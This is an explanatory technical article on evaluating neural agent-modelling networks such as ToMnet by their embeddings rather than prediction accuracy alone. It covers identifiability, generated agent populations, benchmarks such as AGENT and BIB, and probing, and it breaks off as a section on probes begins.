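# Evaluating learned agent models through their internal representations

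## What a learned agent model is, and why prediction accuracy does not settle which is better

Agent modelling means predicting what an agent will do from what it has done before. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program in a game. Older methods start from a hand-written theory of how agents choose, usually that they plan towards a goal with some noise, and work backwards from behaviour to the goal. A learned agent model is a neural network with no such theory built in. It takes in records of many agents' behaviour, condenses each agent's record into a short vector of numbers, and predicts the agent's behaviour from that vector. Engineers want such models for games and teamwork, where a program does better if it can anticipate the other agents. Some researchers also hope to use them to understand artificial agents whose internal workings are hard to interpret.

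The *modeller* is the network that observes and predicts an agent, called the *modelled agent*. An *episode* is one run of a modelled agent in an environment, recorded as a sequence of observations and actions. The modeller stores what it has inferred about the agent in a vector called the *embedding*. Most experiments use artificial agents because the experimenter can make them differ in known ways, such as which object they prefer or how far they can see. Each such property is called a *factor*, and the whole set of agents is called the *population*.

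Two modellers can predict a population equally well but produce very different embeddings of it.

### ToMnet

The usual reference point is ToMnet ("theory of mind network"). Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built it in *Machine Theory of Mind* to observe agents in gridworlds, which are 11-by-11 boards with walls and a few coloured objects. At each step an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. Walking onto one of four objects ends the episode. ToMnet receives the whole board and every move, but never the agent's rewards, identity or policy. It has three parts.

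The *character net* processes the agent's past episodes one at a time. For each time step, it stacks the picture of the board with the action taken, runs the stack through a five-layer convolutional network and averages over the board. An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory along a sequence, then turns the series of results into a vector of two or eight numbers. The character embedding is the sum of the vectors from all past episodes, e = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N, so the order of the episodes makes no difference. With no past episodes, the sum is zero, and ToMnet bases its prediction on what it has learned about the population as a whole.

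The *mental-state net* takes the character embedding and the current episode up to the present step, and produces a second, much larger embedding, with 32 numbers for each square of the board. This second embedding describes what changes within an episode, such as what the agent has seen so far. The character embedding describes the agent rather than its current situation, and "embedding" on its own refers to the character embedding.

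The *prediction net* copies the character embedding onto every square and stacks it with the mental-state embedding and the current board. It passes the result through shared layers, which branch at the end into one output for each kind of prediction. All three parts train together, and in the basic version they train only on prediction error. This training signal doesn't specify what the character net should store, or in which coordinate.

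ToMnet makes three kinds of prediction, and accuracy means how closely these match what the agent then does. It assigns a probability to each of the five possible next moves, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the move the agent made. It also estimates the probability that the agent will consume each object by the end of the episode. Finally, it predicts the share of time the agent will spend on each square, giving less weight to later steps. It makes this prediction at three discount rates, so that one version covers the next few steps and another covers most of the episode.

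Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 agents that were themselves neural networks, and tested it on another 120. On the test agents, the action loss was 1.12 for a version with neither embedding and 0.73 for the full network. Guessing uniformly at random among the five moves would give 1.61. The full network typically assigned a probability of about 48 per cent to the move the agent made, compared with about 33 per cent for the version without embeddings. The embeddings also reduced the object loss from 0.36 to 0.14 and the position loss from 2.53 to 2.04. They therefore improve prediction considerably, even for agents not seen in training. But these losses compare the network's outputs with the agents' behaviour and do not measure the embeddings directly.

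### Four agents and three modellers

An invented example shows what prediction accuracy does not measure. Four agents differ in two independent binary factors, g and c, each coded +1 or −1. For instance, g could be the goal (which of two objects the agent prefers) and c the cost of moving (low or high). Three modellers embed these agents in two dimensions. Modeller A stores each agent as (g, c). Modeller B rotates A's plane by 45 degrees and stores each agent as ((g − c)/√2, (g + c)/√2). Modeller C shrinks A's second axis to a tenth and stores each agent as (g, 0.1c).

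| Agent (g, c) | Modeller A | Modeller B | Modeller C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 0.1) |
| (+1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | (1, −0.1) |
| (−1, +1) | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (−1, 0.1) |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (−1, −0.1) |

Each modeller has seen every agent in two episodes, which give slightly different vectors. In A, the two vectors lie 0.1 to either side of the agent's point along the first axis, so the agent (+1, +1) appears at (1.1, 1) and (0.9, 1). B rotates these points, along with everything else, to about (0.07, 1.48) and (−0.07, 1.34). C has them at (1.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1). The example uses each episode's vector separately, before they are summed.

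All three modellers can make the same predictions. Suppose that A's prediction net takes the point (x, y) and computes the probability of a left turn at some junction as σ(2x + y), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. B's prediction net computes the same probability as σ(0.71x + 2.12y) from B's own coordinates, and C's computes it as σ(2x + 10y) from C's. For the agent (+1, +1), the sum in brackets is 3 in all three nets, which gives a probability of 95 per cent. For (+1, −1), the sum is 1 and the probability is 73 per cent. The predictions from the single-episode points also agree.

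### The argument from invertible changes

The example is an instance of a general argument.

1. Accuracy depends only on the modeller's predictions and on what the agents in fact did.
2. The past episodes reach the predictions only through the embedding. If f is the character net and h is everything downstream of it, the prediction is h(f(past), present).
3. Let T be any change of the embedding that some inverse T⁻¹ undoes exactly. A downstream network that first applies T⁻¹ and then h gives the same output from the changed embedding as h gave from the original.
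4. So the modeller that embeds with T(f(past)), and carries the inverse downstream, makes the same prediction as the original for every agent in every situation. Its accuracy is the same on every test set, however large.

Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one version over the other. It does not measure any property that T alters, such as which coordinate holds which factor or the distance between two agents.

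The argument depends most on the third premise, which requires that a real network be able to contain the inverse. It can for rotations and stretches, because a network's first operation on its input is usually a weighted sum, and new weights can absorb any linear change. In ToMnet, the mental-state net also receives the character embedding, so it must absorb the change too. ToMnet sums vectors to form that embedding, but this doesn't interfere with a linear change, because changing the sum gives the same result as summing the changed vectors. A nonlinear change would have to come after the summing, where ToMnet has no layer to perform it. ToMnet therefore allows a somewhat narrower range than "any invertible change", but one wide enough for A, B and C.

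This freedom may not matter in practice, because training may not arrive at different embeddings even if many would serve. The theory of identifiability addresses this question and gives some support to both sides. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that compute the probability of a label from the inner product of an embedding and a vector for that label, as classifiers and language models do in their last layer. It restates a known theorem: if two such models give exactly the same probabilities everywhere, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one embedding into the other. The theorem rules out every curved change but still allows B and C.

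Exact equality is also an idealisation, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that independently trained models almost never reach it, even on the same data. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the guarantee no longer holds when models are merely close, by constructing pairs whose predictions are arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence but whose embeddings are not related by any linear map. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly equivalent embeddings, never rose above 0.001. This can happen when a model is nearly certain of one label, because the tiny probabilities of the other labels hardly affect the divergence but determine the embedding's position relative to those labels. The same may well apply to models of agents that nearly always make the same move in a given situation.

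The evidence from ordinary training is weaker. Two runs of one image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ended with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations had a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run's representations, and between cars and horses in the other's. The runs' predictions were not close despite the similar losses (the divergence between them was above 1.1), so the case does not directly support the theorem. It does show that comparing scores alone can miss such differences. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which suggests that the problem may shrink with size.

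The last-layer theorem does not apply to ToMnet's character embedding, which has many nonlinear layers after it. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) shows that such an embedding is nearly fixed up to rigid movements if the layers after it neither magnify nor shrink distances too much. Where that condition holds, the result would limit C, whose prediction net has to magnify one axis tenfold. It would still allow B, because a rotation is a rigid movement.

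### Whether the difference matters

A defender of accuracy can accept all of this and still think it doesn't matter. If A, B and C make the same predictions in every situation, they are one model written in three notations, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two notations for one temperature. Nor does an embedding have a true form. People understand each other without any picture of each other's neurons, and their understanding is good because it works. Rabinowitz and colleagues hold this view in part. Citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they write that the measure of such understanding is "how much these models afford for tasks such as prediction and planning". But in the same introduction they also aim to make artificial agents interpretable by representing their behaviour in more digestible forms, which a model can fail to do even if it is useful for prediction and planning.

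ToMnet needed an embedding of eight numbers to train well on the neural-network agents, and at first it was hard to see any structure in that embedding. Structure appeared only with a penalty on the amount of information the embedding could carry. The ToMnet paper attributes the problem to the depth of the prediction net and the lack of any pressure to compress or separate what the embedding stored. In the example, someone who looks at the first coordinate of A learns g. In B, the first coordinate is zero for two agents with opposite values of g, so a reader who does not know the rotation learns nothing from it about either agent. C keeps the factors on separate axes, but two agents that differ only in c lie 0.2 apart, the same distance as two episodes of one agent, so someone looking at a plot might take them for the same agent.

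Reuse is a second purpose that predictions on the original task do not test, because the prediction net, which compensated for the representation's form, is often not reused with it. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a modeller to reconstruct what another agent sees and does, then discarded the decoder and fed the embedding to the policy of a learning agent. The policy's training signal did not reach the modeller, so the policy had to use the embedding as it was. How easy an embedding is to use depends on its form. Suppose a new task requires c, and the learner has few examples and the usual penalty on the squared size of its weights. Reading c from A takes a single weight of 1, from B two weights of 0.71 with opposite signs, and from C a weight of 10. The penalties are 1, 1 and 100, so B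 is as good as A for this task and C is much worse, though all three hold the same information.

There is experimental evidence, though from outside agent modelling, that a model can predict well but transfer poorly to a related task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted trajectories accurately, including those of solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. The forces it gave implied a nonsensical law, which changed depending on the slice of data used. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates the cause of this failure.

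Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared networks that compute the same function in different ways internally. For example, a network built by hand to compute y = |x| with one mechanism for both halves of the V can be retrained on the right half alone, and the left half changes to match. A network that learned the same V from scratch forgets the left half much more, at least when the new slope is not too far from the old. The well-organised networks in the study were either built by hand or came from a system in which people bred images by selecting among them, so the study does not show how often ordinary training produces such networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), which began this line of work, argues that a network's internal representations can be disordered even when all its outputs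 look right.

A defender of prediction accuracy can fairly respond to the orbit study by proposing to test more predictions. Vafa and colleagues themselves tested their transformer's behavior rather than looking inside it. They adapted it to many small artificial tasks and checked whether it treated inputs alike when the underlying state was the same. They preferred this method because a readout from a network's internals can recover a state that the network doesn't use. Accuracy on a broader range of tasks would therefore catch some of what accuracy on one test set misses. It would not show whether people can understand the model, and it would show how hard the model is to reuse only if the tests include retraining.

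Testing on new kinds of agent reveals another limit of a single test set. In their simplest experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that pick among the five moves at random, each with its own fixed probabilities. They drew the probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α determines whether a typical agent strongly favours one move (small α) or spreads its choices (large α). After an agent has made one move, the best estimate of the probability that it will repeat that move is (1 + α)/(1 + 5α), which is 96 per cent for α = 0.01 and 25 per cent for α = 3. ToMnet came close to the best estimate for the kind of agent it had trained on and predicted worse on the other kinds, as one would expect of a network that had learned the wrong prior for them. No test set drawn from the training population could have revealed this. Testing on new kinds of agent still does not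 help in choosing between A, B and C, because without retraining they make the same predictions about every new agent, right or wrong.

### Successful play as evidence

Planning is the other half of the standard that Rabinowitz and colleagues took from Dennett, and success in play might be a stricter test than prediction. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) examines this for language models, using a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two possible actions. The seeker gains a point when both players choose the same action and loses one otherwise, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. Each match has 50 rounds, and each live condition has 20 matches.

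The opponents are programs. Some follow simple rules, such as repeating a choice that won and switching after a loss. Others, labelled ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2, learn about the player by Bayesian updating, and the higher ones also reason about how the player learns. Because the opponents are programs, the experimenters know the true probability q that the opponent will choose action 1 in each round. For the ToM opponents, they also know the belief b, which is the opponent's estimate of the probability that the player will choose action 1. They can therefore score the points won, the forecast of q and the report of b separately. The baseline for the last two is a forecaster that always answers 0.5.

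Training on good moves made Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, play much better against ToM2. On average, it went from losing 13.5 points a match to winning 2.3 as seeker, and from losing 14.4 to losing 1.2 as hider. A second version, trained to name the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing its own, also improved in both roles. Xie and colleagues tested the second version's forecasts on six recorded matches of ten rounds. Its mean squared error for q was 0.131, better than the untrained model's 0.168 but far worse than the 0.052 from always answering 0.5. For b, its error was 0.0161, compared with 0.0105 for a constant answer. The exact figures are not very reliable, because there were only six matches and the questions differed in form from the game, but a model that had learned to track its opponent should still have beaten a constant answer.

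Play can improve without good forecasts because the best reply in this game depends only on whether q is above or below one half. If the true q is 0.55, a forecast of 0.95 leads to the right move despite a squared error of 0.16, while a constant forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.0025 but doesn't indicate which move to make. Many forecasts lead to the same move, just as many embeddings lead to the same forecast, so payoff is a less direct measure of the embedding than accuracy is.

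Success also depended on the opponent. A version trained by reinforcement learning won 38.3 points a match as seeker and 33.4 as hider against the program that repeats winning choices and switches after losing ones. It roughly broke even against ToM2 (+1.0 and +0.5) and lost 8.6 and 17.5 points to GPT-5.4, a much stronger language model. From the first pair of scores alone, it would have seemed excellent at judging opponents.

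Xie and colleagues tested separately whether GPT-5.4, as the player, could form accurate beliefs about its opponent and whether it could use them. Over 24 recorded matches, the model's reports of b had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for the constant. When the experimenters replaced the model's report with the correct b on 54 decisions from six matches, the share of decisions that agreed with the best move rose from 66.7 to 96.3 per cent, and the error of the forecasts of q fell from 0.043 to 0.015. Correct beliefs also led to better choices than beliefs shuffled in from other matches, so the improvement depended on the content of the belief. The model could act on a good description of its opponent but did not reliably form one from the history of play. Xie and colleagues add that a simple rule of thumb could also use the supplied belief, and that none of their measures identifies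 what the model computes internally.

When the prompt named the opponent's type and settings, training directly on forecasts cut Qwen2.5-7B's error for q from 0.081 to 0.010, well below the constant's 0.059. On a fresh set of matches, the same model's error was 0.012 with that information and 0.052 without it. Further training that omitted the information from half the examples reduced the error without it to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training that always included it. The gain came from ToM1 and ToM2, and forecasts of the simplest learner, ToM0, got worse.

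## Generating a population of agents whose properties are known

A researcher has to know an agent's goal and its penalty for moving to check whether an embedding encodes the goal and separates it from the penalty. Records of real behaviour rarely include either. They may include a name, which lets the researcher test whether the embeddings of two episodes from the same person lie close together, but not what those embeddings encode about the person.

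Asking people questions is a weak substitute for using agents whose properties are known. *Limits of Theory of Mind Modelling in Dialogue-Based Collaborative Plan Acquisition* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) uses MindCraft, a dataset of pairs of people building things together in the video game Minecraft. Every 75 seconds, the players answer a question, such as what one of them is making at that moment, and their answers serve as labels. These labels cover only what the designers thought to ask, and human players had an F1 score of just 46 out of 100 on the questions about what someone is making. Most evaluations of embeddings therefore use artificial agents.

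### From factors to a dataset

The planning agents of Rabinowitz and colleagues make a good worked example, because every step is simple. They live on the gridworlds described earlier.

The experimenter first chooses the factors that vary between agents, which in this population are the reward an agent gets from each object and the cost of a move. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew the rewards from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01, which puts nearly all of the reward on one object. The reward factor is therefore in effect the agent's preferred object, with four possible values. In one experiment they also gave a fifth of the agents a cost of 0.5 per move instead of 0.01.

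The next step is to create agents with every combination of the four preferences and two costs. This makes eight kinds of agent, and a fully crossed population contains all eight in known proportions. Drawing each agent's preference and cost independently gives much the same result if the population is large. These agents need no training, because each one finds its best moves by value iteration, which works backwards from the rewards to the value of standing on every square.

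The agents then act on randomly generated boards. Each board has up to four walls at random positions, and the objects and the agent's starting square also vary. If an agent always acted on the same board, a modeller could memorize its route without representing its preference. However, the random walls sometimes shut the agent in, and the episode then ends after 31 steps without a choice.

The experimenter records the observations and actions of each episode, and stores the factors separately so that the modeller never receives them. Testing clustering and stability requires several episodes of every agent. The experimenter then splits the data into training, validation and test sets, either by episode or by agent.

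### Where the agents come from

The simplest agents follow fixed random policies, like those in the Dirichlet experiment described earlier. They have no goals, so they can't be used to test whether a modeller represents goals. Planners have goals, and the experimenter can work out how their behaviour follows from their factors. This predictability is also a weakness, because real agents seldom plan perfectly.

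In reinforcement learning, the experimenter chooses what an agent can see and what earns it a reward, and the agent learns its behaviour by trial and error. Two networks that differ only in their random seed can end up with different habits. Training takes a lot of computation, over 100 million steps for the agents of Rabinowitz and colleagues, so they reduced the number of networks they had to train. They trained each network to prefer one object, then made three more agents from it by swapping the objects in its input, so that a network trained to seek blue would seek pink. Their 120 training agents therefore came from 30 networks. They divided the networks into training and test groups before making the copies, so that the same network could not appear in both groups with different preferences. They also kept only the best 20 of 33 seeds in each condition, so the population underrepresents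 agents that learned badly.

Card games allow other methods of generating agents. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them on two tiny forms of poker. Kuhn poker has three cards, one round of betting and 12 situations in which a player may have to act. Leduc poker has six cards, two rounds and 936 situations. Each agent is a network with three hidden layers of 256 units that takes a situation as input and outputs a probability for each action.

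The method that takes the least computation is to initialise the networks at random and leave them untrained. It fails with the default settings of PyTorch, the software library used, because the resulting agents all behave alike. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across agents in Kuhn poker for two measures: the payoff against an opponent who acts at random, and the probability that the agent checks instead of betting when it moves first with the jack, the lowest card.

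| Population | Payoff against a random opponent | Probability of checking with a jack |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's default initialisation | 0.124 ± 0.022 | 0.500 ± 0.023 |
| Wang and colleagues' initialisation | 0.081 ± 0.258 | 0.505 ± 0.311 |
| PSRO | 0.253 ± 0.096 | 0.386 ± 0.297 |
| NeuPL | 0.145 ± 0.096 | 0.832 ± 0.247 |

The default agents all choose each action with probability close to one half. If both players act at random, the first player wins one chip in a quarter of hands because the opponent folds to a bet, and loses one chip in an eighth of hands by folding. The other outcomes cancel on average, so the first player's average payoff is 0.125, almost exactly what the default agents earn.

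The likely cause is the size of the weights. A network turns its last layer's outputs into probabilities by comparing them, and if all the outputs are near zero, the probabilities are nearly equal. With the common rectified linear units, PyTorch's default weights shrink a typical signal to about 0.4 of its size at each hidden layer, so little of the input reaches the output. Wang and colleagues scale their weights by 2.2, which multiplies the signal by about 1.6 at each layer. They also draw the last layer's biases at random between −1 and 1, so each agent favours some actions whatever its cards. The spread in the probability of checking rises from 0.023 to 0.311. The agents now differ, but in arbitrary ways, since none has learned to play.

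Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is an algorithm that produces agents that play with some purpose. It keeps a pool of policies and finds a Nash equilibrium among them, a mixture where neither player would gain by switching to another policy in the pool. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, adds it to the pool and repeats. The agents earn twice as much against a random opponent as the default ones do, and still differ widely in how they play a jack. But each new policy requires another round of training, and on Leduc poker, PSRO did not converge reliably with the compute available to Wang and colleagues.

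Neural population learning (NeuPL) follows the same scheme but uses one network for all the policies, with an extra input vector that tells the network which policy to play. Wang and colleagues trained 25 policies per player, then made 1,000 new agents, each by blending the vectors of two policies in random proportions. Making new agents this way takes very little computation, but they are all blends of the same few policies, and on average they check with a jack 83 per cent of the time. The vectors also serve as an embedding of the agents. Wang and colleagues note that because NeuPL produces this embedding along with the population, it is hard to compare with their other embedding methods, which they tested on different agents.

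For all three methods, Wang and colleagues calculate properties of the finished policies instead of setting factors in advance. These properties include how often an agent bets or raises and how much the best possible opponent would win from it. The values are as exact as factors set by hand, but the experimenter can't choose how they are distributed or make them independent of each other. Calculating the best possible opponent is feasible only because the games are so small. Planners or trained agents with crossed factors are the better choice for testing whether the embedding separates two named properties, while random networks may be enough for testing whether it distinguishes many individuals.

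### Known agents and new agents

Dividing the data by episode and dividing it by agent give two different tests. *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018) defines them with an *agent-interaction graph*, in which each agent is a node and an edge joins two agents if the data contain episodes in which they met.

Suppose that Alice and Bob have each played Erin, but never each other. The training graph has three nodes and two edges, Alice–Erin and Bob–Erin. The easiest test is on a new match between Alice and Erin, which adds no nodes or edges. A test on a match between Alice and Bob adds an edge but no node. It measures *weak generalisation*, because both players appear in the training data, but never against each other. After training, two new players, Charlie and Davis, play Alice and Bob respectively, and the trained modeller computes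 an embedding of each newcomer from that one match. A test on a match between Charlie and Davis then measures *strong generalisation*, because the test graph adds nodes as well as edges. For agents that act alone, such as those in ToMnet's gridworlds, boards take the place of opponents, so a test of a known agent on a new board measures weak generalisation, and a test of a new agent measures strong generalisation.

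Whether the modeller has trained on an agent matters a good deal when judging that agent's embeddings. A modeller trained on Alice can learn to recognise her, so it may place her episodes together even if it hasn't learned to describe players in general. It can't rely on this with Charlie, who wasn't in its training data.

Stronger tests leave more data unused. If 25 agents all play each other in a tournament, there are 300 pairs. Grover and colleagues split one such population into 15 agents for training, five for validation and five for testing, and used only the matches within each group. That left 125 pairs and excluded the other 175.

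Even strong generalisation covers only new agents from the same source. A modeller could pass with new seeds of familiar kinds of agent and still fail on a combination of factors absent from its training. To test this, an experimenter can leave one combination out of training, such as all agents that prefer blue and have a high movement penalty, while keeping agents that have only one of these properties.

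### AGENT

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), the best-known generated benchmark in this area, also centres on tests of generalisation. It consists of short 3D animations modelled on experiments with infants. In each trial, a model receives one or more familiarisation videos of an agent, usually a simple shape such as a cone, and then a test video in which the same agent's behaviour is either expected or surprising. The trials fall into four scenarios.

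- *Goal preferences.* The agent goes to one of two objects. In the test video it should go to the same object, even if the objects have changed places.
- *Action efficiency.* The agent jumps over a wall to reach its goal. Once the wall is gone, it should walk straight there.
- *Unobserved constraints.* The agent takes a curved path, partly hidden by a screen. When the screen falls, there should be an obstacle behind it that explains the detour.
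- *Cost-reward trade-offs.* The agent overcomes a medium obstacle to reach one object, but only an easy one to reach another. Offered both, it should choose the object for which it made more effort.

To generate each trial, a program draws a scene that meets the requirements of the trial type, assigns the agent's preferences at random, and moves the agent along paths built from hand-written waypoints. This produced 9,240 videos, which Shu and colleagues arranged into 3,360 trials. The training trials contain only expected endings, so a model has no examples of surprising endings to learn from.

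The first of the two baselines, BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), contains a physics simulator and a planner. It infers which rewards and costs would best explain the agent's behaviour, simulates what such an agent would do next, and measures surprise by the distance between the simulated path and the one in the video. The second, ToMnet-G, extends ToMnet with a graph network that represents the agent, objects and obstacles as nodes. It measures surprise in the same way, but predicts the path from a learned character embedding rather than from a plan.

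The score is the share of pairs in which the surprising video gets a higher surprise rating than the expected one. With all trial types in training, BIPaCK scored 0.96, single human observers 0.91 and ToMnet-G 0.86. When Shu and colleagues withheld one trial type at a time and tested on it, BIPaCK fell only to 0.94, but ToMnet-G fell to 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The comparison favours BIPaCK to some extent, since it has physics and planning built in, while ToMnet-G has to learn them, and both received the true positions of everything in the scene instead of the raw video.

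AGENT scores a model's judgements and not its embedding, so it could not tell apart modellers like A, B and C in the earlier example. BIPaCK has no learned embedding to examine. The benchmark doesn't test whether ToMnet-G's character embedding holds each agent's preference between objects, but a researcher could, because that preference is known from the generator.

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), developed at the same time, covers some of what AGENT leaves out: several agents with different preferences, goals that are out of reach, actions that only make a later action possible, and irrational agents. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials, in which an agent might choose a blue object over a red one every time, followed by a test trial that the model must judge as plausible or implausible. BIB has a single fixed split, in which models train on several kinds of scene and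 must combine what they learned from them in the test. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) then applied BIPaCK's approach of explicit inference about the agent to BIB. BIB also scores judgements, so a high score leaves the same question about the embedding open.

### Correlated factors

Suppose the goal g and the cost c have the same value in 90 of 100 agents, and a modeller's embeddings store only g. A researcher trains a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a factor from the embeddings, to predict c. The probe is right for the 90 agents whose factors match and wrong for the other ten, so its 90 per cent accuracy makes the embeddings seem to store c when they don't.

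The best protection is to cross the factors, so that each value of g occurs equally often with each value of c. Drawing the factors independently is less safe in a small population, because they can correlate by chance. Two unrelated binary factors will typically have a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, with 20 agents and about 0.03 with 1,000. If the experimenter can't cross the factors, testing the probe separately on the agents that break the pattern will at least expose the problem.

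Sometimes the environment creates the correlation. Wang and colleagues point out that in Kuhn poker, how often an agent bets almost completely describes its behaviour, because there is so little else to do. Almost any property of a Kuhn player can therefore be partly read from an embedding that holds only this frequency. The remedy is to use a richer game, since crossing the factors doesn't help here.

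When real properties are correlated, a modeller is right to use the correlation for prediction. If most agents that are heavily penalised for moving also prefer the blue object, a modeller that ignores this will predict worse. But an embedding that uses one property as a stand-in for another will mislead anyone who reads or reuses it in a population where the two are not correlated. It therefore makes sense to have both a crossed dataset for testing the embedding and a realistic one for testing the predictions.

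### Factors that never show in behaviour

An experimenter can give an agent a property that has no effect on its behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues included blind agents in their trained population, each with a preferred object that it could not seek because it could not see it. ToMnet's embeddings of these agents correctly contained no information about the preference. If a third of the agents are blind and the four preferences are equally common, a perfect model would identify the preferred object of every sighted agent and be right by chance for a quarter of the blind ones, for a maximum accuracy of 75 per cent. A score of 74 per cent would then be almost perfect, but someone who didn't know the maximum might take it as evidence of a mediocre embedding.

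Other factors are visible in an agent's behavior only some of the time. For example, some planning agents lose 0.5 reward for each move. Their preferred object is worth about 1 and the others about 0, so an agent goes to its preferred object only if the trip is less than two steps longer than the trip to the nearest alternative. Otherwise it goes to the closer object, so its preference is often invisible. An agent that loses only 0.01 per move would travel almost 100 extra steps, more than the episode allows, so its preference is obvious. Particular boards can also hide a preference, since an agent walled into a corner with a single object will consume that object whatever it prefers.

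Agents that differed in field of view provide a weaker case. ToMnet's embeddings clearly distinguished agents with a 3 by 3 view, but hardly separated 7 by 7 from 9 by 9. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that either the agents' past behaviour contains little to tell them apart, or telling them apart does little to improve prediction. If the behaviour is the same, no modeller could do better, but if the difference just doesn't help prediction, another training objective might lead the embeddings to capture it. Training a classifier directly on the episodes to predict the true field of view would help to decide between these explanations. If it succeeds, the episodes contain information that the embedding left out. If it fails, the information may be missing, or the classifier may not be good enough to find it.

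### Regularities of the generator

A program generates the agents' behaviour by following rules, and a modeller may learn those rules instead of the agents' properties. In two types of AGENT's efficiency trials, for example, the agent always moves away from its object at first when there is a costly obstacle to get round. Shu and colleagues found that ToMnet-G used this cue to predict the path and did not use the costs and preferences shown in the familiarisation videos.

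Some trial types test for such shortcuts. In one, the surprising video shows the agent passing straight through a wall, so a model that predicts the straightest path will get it wrong. ToMnet-G scored 1.0 on this type when its training included it, but 0.05 when trained only on the other efficiency trials. In that second case, it rated the detour as more surprising than the walk through the wall in nearly every pair. When trained on the other three scenarios instead, it scored 1.0 again. The error therefore came from the choice of training trials, not from a fixed limit of the network, and a single overall score would have hidden it.

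The task itself can also contain regularities. In MindCraft, each player starts with part of a plan, a graph showing which materials are used to make which others, and a model has to infer the missing links. In 2023, Bara and colleagues reported that features learned from the questions about the players' mental states improved these inferences. A year later, Bortoletto and colleagues made use of structural limits that all the plans share, for example that no material has more than a few outgoing links. Restricting predictions to the links that these limits allow raised the F1 score for a player's own missing links from 23.7 to 57.6, without any mental-state features. Adding the features gave scores between 57.1 and 58.5, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

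Bortoletto and colleagues then tested what the features contained. A probe answered the questions about the players' knowledge with an F1 score of 50.9 from the mental-state features, 49.8 from the internal representation of a model trained only to find a player's own missing links, and 45.1 from random noise. On the questions about intention, the missing-links representation scored higher than the mental-state features, at 14.1 against 10.2. The mental-state features had a clear advantage only on whether a player had finished a given material (60.6 against 51.6). Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the features more probably reflect patterns in the data than mental states, though they add that finding missing links may teach a model something about mental states. Supplying the players' true answers did not help much either, so perhaps the task doesn't require them.

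The study used small, specialised models from an earlier generation, and its episodes came from human players, so only the plans followed the designers' rules. The study also doesn't identify which patterns the features reflect. But the same test applies to artificial populations. If probing a model that never had to represent the agents gives nearly as good a score, the modeller's score is poor evidence that it represents them. We can also give the modeller a different agent's past episodes. Any predictions it still gets right come from the environment or from habits common to the whole population.

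### From small games to people and language models

Rabinowitz and colleagues chose gridworlds because they are easy to control, and list richer environments as future work. They also let ToMnet see the whole board, whereas a person watching someone else usually sees only part of the situation. Both choices make an agent's factors easier to recover, so a modeller that fails in a gridworld will probably fail elsewhere too, but success there is much weaker evidence that it will succeed elsewhere.

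Small games can also make the problem harder. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a classifier using the same kind of embedding picked the right agent out of 500 in 48 per cent of cases in Kuhn poker. It did so in 98 per cent of cases in a version of noughts and crosses with hidden moves, which has about 500,000 situations. An episode of Kuhn poker ends after two or three actions and can't reveal much about an agent, so a poor result on it may be due to the game.

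Studying people raises problems that a larger game would not solve. People learn between episodes, so the property that the embedding should hold may have changed. Their traits are also correlated in ways that the experimenter did not choose. ToMnet, the poker encoders and the modellers of Grover and colleagues were developed and tested on artificial agents, and modellers could rank differently when tested on people.

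Language-model agents are more promising because an experimenter can partly control them. The experimenter can instruct a model to prefer a certain object, run it many times from the same point, and estimate the probability of each move, none of which is possible with a person. But the model may follow the instruction only some of the time, or in a way that also changes other behaviour. Before treating the instruction as the true value of a factor, the experimenter would have to check that agents with different instructions behave differently, and in the intended way.

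## Whether the embedding holds a property, and whether the model uses it

Suppose that a probe predicts agents' movement costs from a modeller's embeddings with 90 per cent accuracy. Three claims that might be drawn from this result each need their own evidence: that the embeddings represent cost, that the modeller learned this representation, and that it uses the representation to make predictions.

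*Decodability* means that someone can work out the factor from the embedding. A probe that succeeds on new agents shows this. Determining whether training put the factor there requires a comparison with the same network before training. *Use* means that the modeller's predictions depend on the factor as the embedding stores it. To test this, the experimenter has to change the embedding and see what happens to the predictions.

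A probe can decode a factor from an untrained network's embedding, because the network passes on some of its input. A factor can also be decodable without affecting the predictions, if the prediction net doesn't use that part of the embedding. And a modeller may use a factor that a probe fails to find, if the embedding stores it in a form too complicated for the probe.

### Training a probe

Take the population of planning agents described earlier, with four preferred objects and two movement costs. A test for cost has five steps.

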